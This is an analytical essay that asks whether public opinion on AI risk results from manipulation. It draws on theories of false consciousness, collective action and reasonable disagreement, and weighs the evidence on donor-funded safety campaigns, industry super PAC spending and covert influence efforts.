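Some theories explain widespread false beliefs without assuming that anyone deceived people. In Marxist theory, false consciousness means mistaken beliefs that lead people to accept arrangements that harm them. Michael Rosen, in *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*, says the idea was meant to explain why a large oppressed majority so often fails to overthrow a small ruling group. The Marxist answer, as he presents it, is that the majority accepts its rulers as legitimate. The rulers do not have to trick anyone, because something in the structure of society produces the beliefs that the society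 needs to survive.

Rosen's main objection is that nobody has explained how a society could produce the beliefs that would preserve it. He compares the claim that societies do this with the statement that giraffes have long necks because long necks help the species survive. That statement sounds mysterious until biologists add the mechanism. Giraffes vary, those that can reach more leaves have more offspring, and the offspring inherit their long necks. Rosen finds no similar mechanism for societies and beliefs, and no good evidence that societies generally produce beliefs that would preserve them.

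A common reply is that the rulers own the newspapers and run the schools. Rosen finds it unsurprising that powerful people believe what suits them. He thinks the difficult question is why other people accept those ideas when they are worse off because of them, and that owning the press does not explain this.

He also criticizes an argument much like the three-step one. A Marxist may reason that capitalist societies are oppressive, that their members accept them, and that they must therefore be deceived. To reach that conclusion, the Marxist has to rule out every other reason people might have for putting up with oppression, such as fear or the lack of a workable alternative.

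### Going along without being fooled

People may also put up with a harmful arrangement because none of them can change it alone. Rosen compares the oppressed to hostages held by a lone gunman. Each hostage may know that together they could overpower him, but they have no way to organize. The philosopher Joseph Heath made a similar argument in 2000 using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

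In an invented example, ten people are held hostage and any four of them could overpower the gunman. Each hostage values freedom at 100 points and the danger of joining an attack at minus 20, whether or not the attack succeeds. One person's decision changes the result only if exactly three others attack. If *p* is the probability of that, the expected gain from joining is 100*p* − 20, so joining is worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.2. Hostages who expect nobody else to attack will stay put, and so will those who expect more than enough others to do so. All ten may therefore remain captive even if they want to be free and understand their situation perfectly.

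In a large population, one person's choice has almost no chance of deciding the outcome. An illustrator who thinks that image generators are ruining the profession may use one anyway, because refusing would lose clients and save nobody's job. The illustrator's behavior is therefore not a sign of approval, and there is no approval for clever advertising to explain.

Lorna Finlayson (2014), in *On Mountains and Molehills*, objects that the hostage example shows only how perfectly rational people could fail to resist. Real people are not perfectly rational, and an explanation that could be true may still be the wrong one. She remarks that magic beans would also explain why people do not revolt. This is a strong objection to anyone who uses game theory to dismiss false consciousness without examining the particular case.

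Another of her objections is less convincing. She argues that if the hostages are all alike and rational, and know this about each other, they will all reach the same decision, so each should choose between everyone attacking and nobody attacking. But one hostage's decision does not cause the others', so many game theorists would reject this reasoning.

Finlayson reports two other arguments by Heath. One is that calling the oppressed irrational is patronizing. The other is that if false beliefs were the obstacle, decades of exposing them should have removed it. She replies that Marx never thought exposing an illusion was enough, because the conditions that produced it also had to change.

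*Ideology vs. Collective Action*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, sensibly proposes that researchers decide between the two explanations by investigating each case. It argues that several philosophers have tried and failed to show that one of them is fatally flawed. The explanations can also work together. Buchanan (2025), in *The Explanatory Power of Ideology*, rejects the claim that failures of collective action make the concept of ideology unnecessary. Barrett, in *Ideology Critique and Game Theory*, argues that we can use game theory to see where criticizing people's beliefs would change nothing and how it could sometimes have a large effect.

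The obvious way to test a claim of manipulation about AI is to ask people what they want. If most of them privately want development to slow and it continues anyway, that doesn't require anyone to have deceived them. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop. Companies have continued, which is better explained by most voters caring much less about AI than about prices, and by each company and country fearing that a rival would go ahead without it.

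### Honest disagreement

The philosopher John Rawls thought that free people who reason well will go on disagreeing. He called such disagreement the "normal result of the exercise of human reason", in a phrase Julian Müller quotes, and called its causes the "burdens of judgment". Evidence can be complex and contradictory, and people who agree on what is relevant can still weigh it differently, partly because of their life experience. People can therefore disagree without anyone having lied.

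Of the two groups that disagreed in the 2023 forecasting project, one reasoned from the usual slow pace of change and the other from past extinctions. No rule determines which is the better guide to AI.

Rawls was mainly concerned with religious and moral doctrines, which people can dispute forever. Forecasts about AI are different because people can eventually see which was closer, unless humanity has gone extinct. Rawls also didn't think that all disagreement is reasonable. Some people do believe things because someone lied to them, and his argument only removes the presumption that people who disagree must have been lied to.

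### An explanation open to every side

Any camp in the AI debate can explain disagreement by manipulation, because each has powerful opponents with a motive. People who fear AI can point to the companies' money, and people who don't can point to the philanthropists who fund research on catastrophe. Each side can also say that the other's explanation is part of the deception. Buchanan's concept of ideology applies just as widely. He defines an ideology as an evaluative map of the social world, typically one that divides it into an ingroup and an outgroup, and both revolutionary movements and defenders of the existing order can have one.

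Proof that people were manipulated into a belief about AI doesn't show that the belief is false. Suppose investigators proved that a company had secretly paid for articles calling human extinction from AI absurdly unlikely, and that the articles had convinced a million people. Extinction might still be unlikely. Concluding otherwise because the company paid for the articles would be the "genetic fallacy", judging whether a belief is true by where it came from.

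Rosen adds that although a dubious motive never disproves an idea, it is reasonable to consider why people hold the idea when neither logic nor evidence gives independent grounds for deciding whether it is true. Extinction forecasts are closer to that condition than most claims because there are no past cases to check them against. Evidence that a forecaster's employer profits from a low estimate, or that a campaigner's income depends on a high one, therefore matters more here than in a dispute that measurement can settle.

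### What the defenders can answer

Sometimes a small group has deceived the public. In December 1953, after research had linked cigarettes to cancer, the heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. In their "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", published in more than 400 newspapers the following month, they denied that there was proof of the link. A 1969 tobacco company memo described the strategy as "Doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades. Someone who had ruled out manipulation as an explanation in 1960 would have missed this deception.

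Other defenders argue that power can work without lies. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the sociologist Steven Lukes distinguished between winning an open argument, keeping a subject off the agenda, and shaping what people want so that no argument starts. He drew on Matthew Crenson's study of two neighboring steel cities in Indiana with similar pollution. East Chicago, where several companies operated, acted against air pollution in 1949, while Gary, which U.S. Steel dominated, did not act until 1962.

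Lukes's student John Gaventa tried to test the idea in *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), a study of an Appalachian valley where a British-owned company controlled most of the land and miners rarely protested against obvious inequality. Gaventa investigated how their silence had begun, how the company's values had reached them, and whether people protested more where its control was weaker. The study answers part of Rosen's objection, since it proposes a mechanism and looks for evidence of it. But miners who depend on a company for their jobs and land also have a good reason to keep quiet about what they want. Comparing places where the company had more and less control therefore shows that power matters, but not whether it changed people's wishes or only frightened them.

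Marco d'Eramo objects to the critics' vocabulary. Reviewing Jan-Werner Müller's *What Is Populism?* (2016) in New Left Review, he complained that "populist" is nearly always a name people give their opponents. He also found Müller's definition of populism circular, because it builds in the features Müller dislikes. Most of the book's examples come from the right, with Orbán appearing 14 times and Trump 12. The definition excludes the People's Party, the American movement of the 1890s that called itself populist.

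Müller can reply that a technical term need not match a party's name, and that he explicitly says Bernie Sanders, whom journalists often call a populist, is not one. The criticism still applies to much everyday use of the word. Someone who dismisses critics of AI companies as populists stirred up by demagogues is also explaining disagreement by manipulation.

In an interview with Kempf (2026), *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that economic populism is good for democracy because it pushes politicians to regulate business. He and Taeku Lee, whose work included surveys of 36,000 people in four countries, found that populist opinions fall into two clusters, which often coexist in the same voter. One concerns economic unfairness, such as the belief that the rules are rigged, and goes with hostility to billionaires and large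 corporations but warm feelings toward minorities and immigrants. The other concerns political failure, such as the belief that it does not matter who wins elections.

Culpepper defends anger at powerful companies, but his argument offers little support for manipulation explanations. The survey statement closest to such an explanation, that "a small and secretive group" runs the world, belongs to the political cluster, which he associates with bad populism. He also thinks that the public already wants regulation but is occupied with other concerns until a scandal makes that wish prominent, so on his account voters don't need to be freed from deception.

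On AI, Culpepper says that the people want guardrails and the elite want to "let it rip". The polls support the claim about the public. But in Pew's 2024 surveys, AI experts worried about weak regulation almost as often as the public did, so "the elite" has to mean politicians, donors and company heads, and they disagree among themselves too. Culpepper concedes that Anthropic says it wants regulation, but suspects that its chief executive wants it on his own terms.

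### People who want to believe

People hold some false beliefs because they find them useful, without anyone manipulating them. In *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness*, Kogelmann (2025) starts from the social theorist Jon Elster's challenge to explain how the ideas of a ruling class come to prevail over all others. Kogelmann argues that control of the media is not enough to explain this. If many readers wanted a newspaper critical of the rulers, some rich owner would make money by publishing one, whatever the interests of rich people as a class. When every outlet supports the same view, there is probably some demand for it among readers.

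Kogelmann suggests two reasons for that appetite. Believing that the system is fair spares people the thought that others exploit them, and it can motivate them to do well within it. He cites economists' models of why 60% of Europeans but only 29% of Americans believe that the poor are trapped in poverty, although mobility is similar in both places. In these models, believing that effort is rewarded is more useful where the safety net is weaker.

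People cannot believe whatever they like, but they can choose which evidence to look at. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, never take the test. They greatly underestimate their own risk and plan their lives as if they were healthy, while people with a confirmed diagnosis adjust their plans.

Beliefs on both sides of the AI debate can offer this kind of comfort. An engineer at an AI company may find it reassuring to believe that the danger is slight, and a campaigner may enjoy the thought of helping to save the world. The evidence about future systems is ambiguous enough to allow either view of the danger. But this explanation is as easy to abuse as the charge of manipulation, because people can use either one to explain an opponent's view without answering it.

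### Four tests

A manipulation explanation becomes checkable when its author can supply four things:

1. A named agent, meaning a person or organization that tried to change what people believed.
2. A channel by which its messages reached the people concerned.
3. A change of belief after they were exposed to the messages.
4. A difference between them and similar people who were not exposed.

Each requirement responds to an objection. Requiring an agent with a documented plan addresses Popper's point that outcomes are often unintended, and requiring a channel supplies the mechanism that Rosen found missing. The last two requirements separate the effect of the messages from opinions that people already held or would have formed anyway.

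Kogelmann summarizes three studies that nearly meet the requirements by comparing places with and without access to a broadcaster. In Nazi Germany, better radio reception was associated with more anti-Semitism, but only in areas with a history of it. In other areas, a one-standard-deviation increase in radio access was associated with 28% fewer deportations of Jews and 45% fewer letters to a Nazi newspaper. In Ukraine's 2014 elections, Russian television raised the vote for pro-Russian candidates where they were already popular and lowered it in precincts where they had previously won less than 30%. Fox News increased support for George W. Bush in 2000 by 2.6% among Republicans and perhaps 3.7% among independents, and reduced it by 0.5% among Democrats.

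Propaganda in these studies mainly strengthened what people already thought, and it sometimes backfired, so an average can hide its effect. If a campaign pushes half of a town 5 points one way and the other half 5 points the other way, the average change is zero even though everyone's opinion has changed.

The effects can also be too small to explain a majority. In a town that is 40% Republican, 40% Democratic and 20% independent, and treating the Fox figures as percentage points, the channel would have added 0.4 × 2.6 + 0.2 × 3.7 − 0.4 × 0.5, or about 1.6 points, to Bush's vote. That is enough to decide a close election. But 66% of Americans told Navigator Research that they wanted more regulation of AI, and if a campaign of similar strength had raised that figure, it would still have been about 64% without the campaign.

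Meeting all four requirements shows that someone changed people's beliefs, but not that they used deception, since a truthful health campaign would also meet them. To show deception, an investigator has to establish that the messages were false or misleading and that the agent knew it. In the tobacco case, the companies' own documents are strong evidence of what they knew. The comparison is weaker, because the advertisement ran nationwide and left no obvious group of similar Americans who had not been exposed to the campaign. The broadcasting studies have a good comparison, but their figures provide little evidence of what the broadcasters knew.

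### Alfour's "Spectre"

Gabriel Alfour's 2026 essay presenting ControlAI's 112 signatures is a harder case because it names no manipulator. Alfour asks why so many people who fear extinction from AI have avoided saying so to the public and politicians, and blames something he calls "The Spectre".

Alfour describes several options open to people worried about AI. An investor can put money into Anthropic, an engineer can join a company's safety team or a group that tests models, and a policy specialist can join a think tank that hardly mentions extinction. Each choice is defensible, but he thinks it is no coincidence that none of them involves telling people plainly about the danger. He attributes this pattern to an optimization process that has run for a decade, not to "a single person or group". He says the process grew out of fear, a taste for overly clever plans, the drive to build human-level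 AI, and the self-interest of people with ties to AI companies.

Alfour does not claim that anyone planned this, so Popper's point about unintended outcomes does not count against him. Rosen's point does, because an optimization process needs something to do the selecting, as survival does for giraffes. Alfour partly answers it by describing how he raised money for ControlAI. People repeatedly asked him why he did not run a less problematic project, and the group began with short campaigns, including one on deepfakes, before it could fund its work on superintelligence. If funders prefer projects that do not embarrass their friends at AI companies, organizations that avoid the subject will grow and the others will struggle.

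That is a real mechanism, and researchers could test it using grant records. They could count how often organizations mention extinction in their reports and briefings, then compare those whose funders have a stake in AI companies with similar ones whose funders do not. They could also check whether an organization mentions extinction less after receiving a grant from a funder with such a stake. The essay contains no such comparison.

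| | Russian television in Ukraine | Alfour's Spectre |
|---|---|---|
| Named agent | Russian government | None |
| Channel | Television broadcasts | Funding and social approval |
| Change after exposure | Votes moved in both directions | Not measured |
| Similar people not exposed | Precincts without reception | Not identified |

Two of the explanations that political theorists offer in place of manipulation also fit his facts. The first is a collective action problem. An organization may fear sounding extreme if it alone mentions extinction, but would gladly mention it if the others did. A joint statement would then help more than accusations of avoidance. The second is honest disagreement. One reader of the essay found the arguments for catastrophe solid but wondered whether their own judgment was skewed, since so many people think the arguments absurd. This reader also disliked the control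 over computers and private life that a ban would seem to need. Another reader pointed out that people have different talents, and that experiments by safety researchers give campaigners something to show politicians.

The critic who had checked what five MPs said about AI argued that if Alfour treats doing other work as a symptom of the Spectre, he has to show that his own approach clearly works better. He could do this, for instance, by pointing to many lawmakers who have made AI takeover one of their core issues. Alfour replied that he only meant to show that a cluster of organizations had avoided the subject.

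The signatures are decent evidence that the experts who predicted failure were wrong, but they cannot show why the experts predicted it, and a mistaken prediction may be honest. The critic also reasonably said that it matters what the experts had advised. Telling a campaigner to concentrate on deepfakes is different from telling one to support government testing of AI models.

The essay is weakest where it anticipates objections. Alfour calls it fair to ask whether the method works outside Britain, or whether signing a statement is the same as passing a law, but then asks readers why those questions were their first thoughts. He also writes that people affected by the Spectre experience it as professionalism, not avoidance. If raising an objection and having a clear conscience can both be symptoms, nothing a critic says could count against the theory, and Orbán's supporters could explain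 away a lost election in the same way.

Alfour is also optimistic about persuasion, which he calls "literally the easiest step". He reasons that lawmakers naturally care about staying alive and that most have never heard of the danger. This is close to the doctrine that truth is manifest, although he blames silence more than lies. ControlAI's later results suggest persuasion is harder than he claims, since slightly more than half of the uncommitted politicians who met its staff did not sign.

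### "AI populism"

Jasmine Sun defines AI populism as a worldview in which AI is "an elite political project to be resisted". People who hold it believe out-of-touch billionaires are forcing AI on an unwilling public in order to cut jobs and watch the population. Whether they personally find ChatGPT useful does not much matter.

This is populism in a looser sense than Jan-Werner Müller's, because a resident who opposes a data center because its owners are rich and remote does not claim to be the only voice of the real people. The belief also doesn't explain disagreement by manipulation, since someone can force a technology on people without deceiving them. It would do so if its holders added that anyone who likes AI must have fallen for the industry's marketing.

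Sun reports hearing in Washington that all the money was on one side and "all the people" on the other. The polls do not support the claim about the people. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 47% of voters preferred a data center with safety rules to no data center, and in Quinnipiac's September poll, 19% wanted AI companies to keep their current pace or speed up.

Sun mostly explains the backlash without appealing to manipulation, drawing on the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, who argues that people resist technologies that replace their work and accept those that let them do new things. Sun adds that most people know nobody at an AI company and have no say in what the companies build. Sun's friends in the industry complain that blocking a local data center only moves it elsewhere. Sun thinks they are probably right but missing the point, since people who feel powerless use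 whatever leverage they have. As in Heath's account of collective action, such protesters need not have any false beliefs. They may know that the data center will be built in another state and still oppose it because the planning meeting is the only place where anyone has to listen to them.

According to Sun, politicians also use AI to justify policies they already wanted, such as Sanders's tax on billionaires. This gives them a motive to stoke the backlash, but it does not show that they changed anyone's mind.

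Manipulation is most tempting as an explanation for the violence that prompted the article. In spring 2026 a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He had joined an online forum for people who want to pause AI and had written about extinction. This doesn't show that campaigners radicalized him, since he may have joined because he was already angry. A fair test would also have to consider the other members, who read the same messages and attacked nobody. Sun says that the attacker's exact motive is unknown and does not hold writing about AI safety responsible, but also thinks violence is to be expected from the more inflammatory rhetoric.

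Frey's idea is easier to test than an explanation that blames demagogues. If he is right, hostility to AI should be strongest among people whose work it replaces, whichever politicians they listen to. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study, people with managerial or professional jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than others did, which is weak evidence for his view. A better test would survey people in the same occupation before and after some of them lost work to AI, and compare how the two groups' answers changed.

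## Evidence on whether campaigns have shaped opinion about AI

People on every side of the AI debate say that wealthy people or companies have manufactured the opinions they dislike. Some blame philanthropists who fear catastrophe, some blame investors who oppose regulation, and some blame AI companies for frightening people about their own products. Each claim should be tested the same way, by checking whether it identifies who influenced people and through what channel, whether those people changed their beliefs after exposure, and whether they differed from similar people who were not exposed.

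### The accusations and the replies

In November 2025 David Sacks wrote on X that public distrust of AI was not organic. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of donors from effective altruism, a movement that uses data and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Sacks relied on a count by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on technology and the media, of more than $1 billion from a few donors, chiefly Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), replied that it funds nonpartisan work on AI's risks and also expects enormous benefits from the technology.

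In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng accuses some organizations of surveying the public to find whichever message will turn people against AI, and then spreading it. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction from AI.

Critics of the AI industry accuse Leading the Future of manufacturing opposition to regulation. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Bloomberg that it supports "a smart national regulatory framework for AI", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

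Sacks also accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending the rules to suit the company they are supposed to restrain. Ng similarly says that big companies call AI dangerous to block free open-source competitors. Anthropic's answer is that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including Anthropic (*Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, 2026, a Washington Post story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer).

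### How far messages move people

Experiments give a rough idea of how much a campaign can achieve. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some randomly chosen voters and not others. Their best estimate was that contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in American general elections. Campaigns did better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

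Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 political advertisements on about 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. The average advertisement moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

Opinion on AI may be easier to change than a vote for president. Majorities of both parties want more regulation, so voters get no clear signal from their party, much as with a ballot measure.

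*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the closest test on AI itself. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI catastrophe, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one step. On a ten-point scale the effect was 0.31 points, which could be chance after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

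Reading about extinction therefore changes minds a little. But every group, including the people who had just read the catastrophe headlines, still worried more about present harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, than about catastrophe.

These results put a limit on how much one more message can change opinion, but not on how much years of coverage have already changed it. By 2024 nearly everyone in the control group must have come across warnings about AI, so the comparison is between people who had heard a lot and people who had heard a little more. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions right after the reading, and effects measured that soon often fade.

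### What the donors' money bought

The billion-dollar figure depends heavily on what it includes. In a post preserved in *Test Information Space*, a public collection of bookmarks, Weiss-Blatt explains that two earlier summaries had found $500 million and $883 million. She passed $1 billion by adding $665 million said to belong to the Future of Life Institute, which received a gift of cryptocurrency from the Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin in 2021.

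Later counts are larger but less precise. Pirate Wires, an opinion outlet, says that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave out $1.25 billion in 2025, but that total isn't specific to AI because the movement also funds global health. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* examines a Bull Moose Project report that puts the donors' spending at $5.9 billion and their gifts to candidates, advocacy groups and AI safety organizations at $611 million. Pixel Envy points out that the project shares an address and financial connections with an institute overseen by Trump's former chief of staff.

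The donors are named people with a stated purpose, and even the smallest of these sums is a lot of money. The accusation is weaker on how the money would have influenced opinion, because most of it did not pay for messages to the public. According to the Inquirer, donors spent the past decade urging elite institutions to take extinction seriously, and those institutions trained people who then found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and government. Roytburg adds that Open Philanthropy funded technical research on making AI systems safe.

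Paying for public persuasion is fairly new. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on them, or $1.2 million a year, which is about 0.2% of the $665 million. ControlAI, the British group that asks lawmakers to sign its statement, got about 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration then brought it 1.6 million views, and a SciShow episode it sponsored brought 1.8 million.

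If all 3.4 million views came from different American adults, of whom there are roughly 265 million, and one viewer in ten changed their mind, national opinion would move by about 0.1 percentage points. On the same assumptions, a video by Drew Spartz, who posts about AI safety, would add about 0.4 points. It had 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in its title. Even SciShow's host, Hank Green, who did the paid post, said he leans toward thinking the idea that AI would kill everyone is silly.

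That calculation leaves out free news coverage. The 2023 statement on extinction reached newspapers around the world at almost no cost, and donors had helped build the field it came from. News coverage is therefore the most plausible way donors could have changed public opinion, and also the hardest to measure.

### Whether people fear what the campaigners stress

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not about what the billionaire donors discuss. If these donors had manufactured the public's fears, those fears should resemble their own.

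The campaigners' own research supports Adelstein. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which warnings would move people to act, for instance by signing a petition. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn at random from 18, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person did this 15 times, seeing each message about three times. A message scores above zero if people pick it as best more often than as worst.

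The messages covered six themes. Jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. It did best among 18-to-24-year-olds, where it came fourth.

Some message has to come last in any ranking, so this doesn't show that extinction messages have no effect. Nobody checked whether respondents later signed a petition. But the researchers had good reason to hope for the opposite result, since some of them work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists concerned about AI safety. They also report that in an earlier five-country survey, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

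The paper also confirms much of what Ng complains about. It argues that campaigners who worry about catastrophe should talk about jobs and children, because those subjects can build support for rules that would also reduce the larger risks. Ng would call that picking whichever concern sways people. The campaigners could reply that the harms are real and that every political movement leads with what its audience cares about. Both descriptions fit, but the practice becomes deceptive if a campaigner exaggerates the harm to jobs or does not believe in it.

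The test also gets weaker as campaigners follow this advice. Once they talk mainly about jobs and children, a match between public fears and campaign messages could mean either that the campaign created the fears or that it copied them. The fears clearly predate the message test, because the five-country survey dates from June 2025, four months earlier.

### Timing

Opinion about AI has changed, but hardly at all on the claim that donors paid to promote, that AI could endanger humanity. In Ipsos polls, the share of Americans who think so has stayed near 60% since 2023, through the extinction statement, the call to prohibit superintelligence and the paid videos.

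Opinion about AI's everyday effects did worsen. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter post, cites a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which the share expecting more harm than good had reached 55%. Campaigners had begun to talk about everyday harms by then, but so had others. Companies were blaming layoffs on AI, and people were blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through all the well-known open letters and rose only in late August 2025, when news spread of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

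### China and the United States

Sacks's main evidence was polling in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. He attributed the American figure to "propaganda money".

Both numbers come from an Ipsos survey reported in Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index. The figure was 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands. The Dutch were slightly warier than Americans, even though the campaigns in this dispute are mostly American and British. The American figure had also risen by 4 points since 2022, a period when, according to Sacks, the donors were funding a campaign of fear.

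Wariness is common across Europe. Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* reports a King's College London study in which most people in Britain expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. American warnings could have caused this wariness by spreading abroad in English, but one would then have to explain why they worked as well on the Dutch as on Americans.

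Several other things could produce the gap with China:

- Ipsos asks people whether they agree that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, so acquiescence bias may raise the figure more in some countries than in others.
- Its online samples in China are more urban, educated and affluent than the population, and richer people tend to be more hopeful about AI.
- Trust in government differs enormously. Few Americans trust theirs to regulate AI, while most people do in Indonesia, one of the most optimistic countries.
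- The Chinese state controls the country's media and promotes AI, so propaganda may have raised the Chinese figure instead of lowering the American one.

Comparing two countries that differ in all these ways cannot isolate the effect of donations. A better study would list grants for public campaigns in many countries and test whether opinion of AI worsened more where donors spent more per person.

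The record supports Ng better than Sacks. Donors have given very large sums, some campaigners pay for videos, and some choose their messages by testing what alarms people. But fear of extinction does not explain America's distrust of AI, because that fear has been steady and is not people's main worry. Nobody has tested whether the newer messages about jobs and children have added to existing concerns. Some investors have suggested instead that the Chinese government secretly funds protests against data centers. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* found little evidence for that, and the investors could not tie particular opponents to China.

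### Industry money against regulation

Leading the Future's funders are easy to identify from its filing with the Federal Election Commission. *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that the group received $50.3 million between August and December 2025. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, and the AI company Perplexity gave $100,000. The rest was bank interest.

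The organization announced $125 million for the same period. That total includes affiliated funds and nonprofits, some of which do not have to name their donors (NOTUS, 2026). By the end of March, the super PAC had raised $75.5 million, about 99% of it from four people: Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the Brockmans (Transformer, *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, 2026).

The other side also had concentrated funding. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First Action, which backs candidates who favor more oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* relays CNBC's tally of both camps' reported spending on congressional candidates by 20 October.

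| | Primaries | General elections |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | about $26 million | about $8 million |
| Groups favoring stronger safeguards | $32.1 million | $6.9 million |

The industry network did not outspend its opponents in these races, and its advertisements said little about AI. The Los Angeles Times describes a strategy, borrowed from the cryptocurrency industry, of talking about whatever voters care about and leaving out the donors' own interests. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm praised a candidate as a "MAGA warrior". In New York, its Democratic arm attacked Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, for having worked at Palantir, a contractor for the immigration authorities. Voters could learn nothing about AI regulation from these advertisements, so the advertisements can hardly have turned anyone against it.

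### Covert campaigns

Leading the Future's sister nonprofit, Build American AI, tried to change public opinion about AI and concealed some of its role. Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, reported in WIRED that a marketing agency had offered her a place in the campaign. The terms, quoted in the newsletter Obsolete, were $5,000 per TikTok video for presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. *The Influence Machine* says that the agency wanted lifestyle creators with left-of-center audiences, and that viewers would not have learned who had paid.

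In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston (2026) investigated the news site The Wire by Acutus after "Michael Chen", who said he was a reporter there, emailed an advocacy group for comment. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) describes Johnston's employer, the Midas Project, as a group that investigates AI companies, so he is not a neutral source. But much of his evidence can be checked. The site's public code contained a button labeled "Generate Story Draft" and fields for an "AI interviewer". A detection program classed 69% of the site's 94 articles as wholly AI-written and another 28% as partly AI-written.

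The evidence linking the site to Leading the Future was at first indirect. A Republican publicist had shared the site's articles, his firm listed the consultancy Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive had co-founded Leading the Future. Those links alone would be weak evidence, but Leading the Future then said that an outside vendor had used the site without its knowledge and that it had dismissed the vendor. The statement confirms a connection, and no public evidence contradicts the group's claim that it did not know.

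PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* goes further and says OpenAI appears to be behind the campaign. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI says it has given nothing to any super PAC, does not direct Leading the Future, and rejects astroturfing (disguising a paid campaign as a popular movement). Obsolete gives reasons to doubt this account. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped set up Leading the Future, although he says he is not involved in running it, and the director of Build American AI called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter. OpenAI denied being a funder. The money in the filings is Brockman's own, so a corporate role remains unproved.

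Lorenz and Johnston later connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The second posed as an enemy of AI and posted violent images. If the connection is right, this is the most deceptive conduct documented in the dispute, since impersonating the safety movement in this way would make it look dangerous. In January, Johnston's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026) had also pointed to suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced chips out of China, but it did not establish that anyone had paid them.

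The news site reached very few people. Johnston found only four links to it on X, from fairly obscure accounts, and one reader of his article called the affair deceptive but largely inconsequential. The influencer videos may have reached far more people, but no total is public.

Public opinion moved away from the industry's position after its campaign began. Leading the Future started in August 2025, and support for more regulation rose in Navigator Research's polls from that December to October 2026. Few people oppose regulation, so the industry can't have manufactured much opposition. Support might have risen further without the campaign, and its messages about China may have persuaded the people who saw them. Testing that would require surveying people who saw the messages and comparing them with similar people who didn't.

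### Influence without persuasion

A campaign can determine whether an AI bill becomes law without changing any voter's mind. Suppose 62 senators privately favor a safety bill that needs 60 votes. If three of them withhold their votes to avoid hostile advertising in their home states, the bill fails even though opinion polls show no change.

The cryptocurrency industry seems to have worked this way. Its super PAC, Fairshake, and affiliated funds spent $133 million on congressional races in 2024, including $40 million to help unseat the head of the Senate Banking Committee. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger AI rules, told Bloomberg that lawmakers in both parties fear the AI industry will do the same. *The Influence Machine* cites policy contacts in Washington who say advisers are telling members of Congress to avoid taking positions in favor of AI safety.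 This account is secondhand and comes from the industry's opponents.

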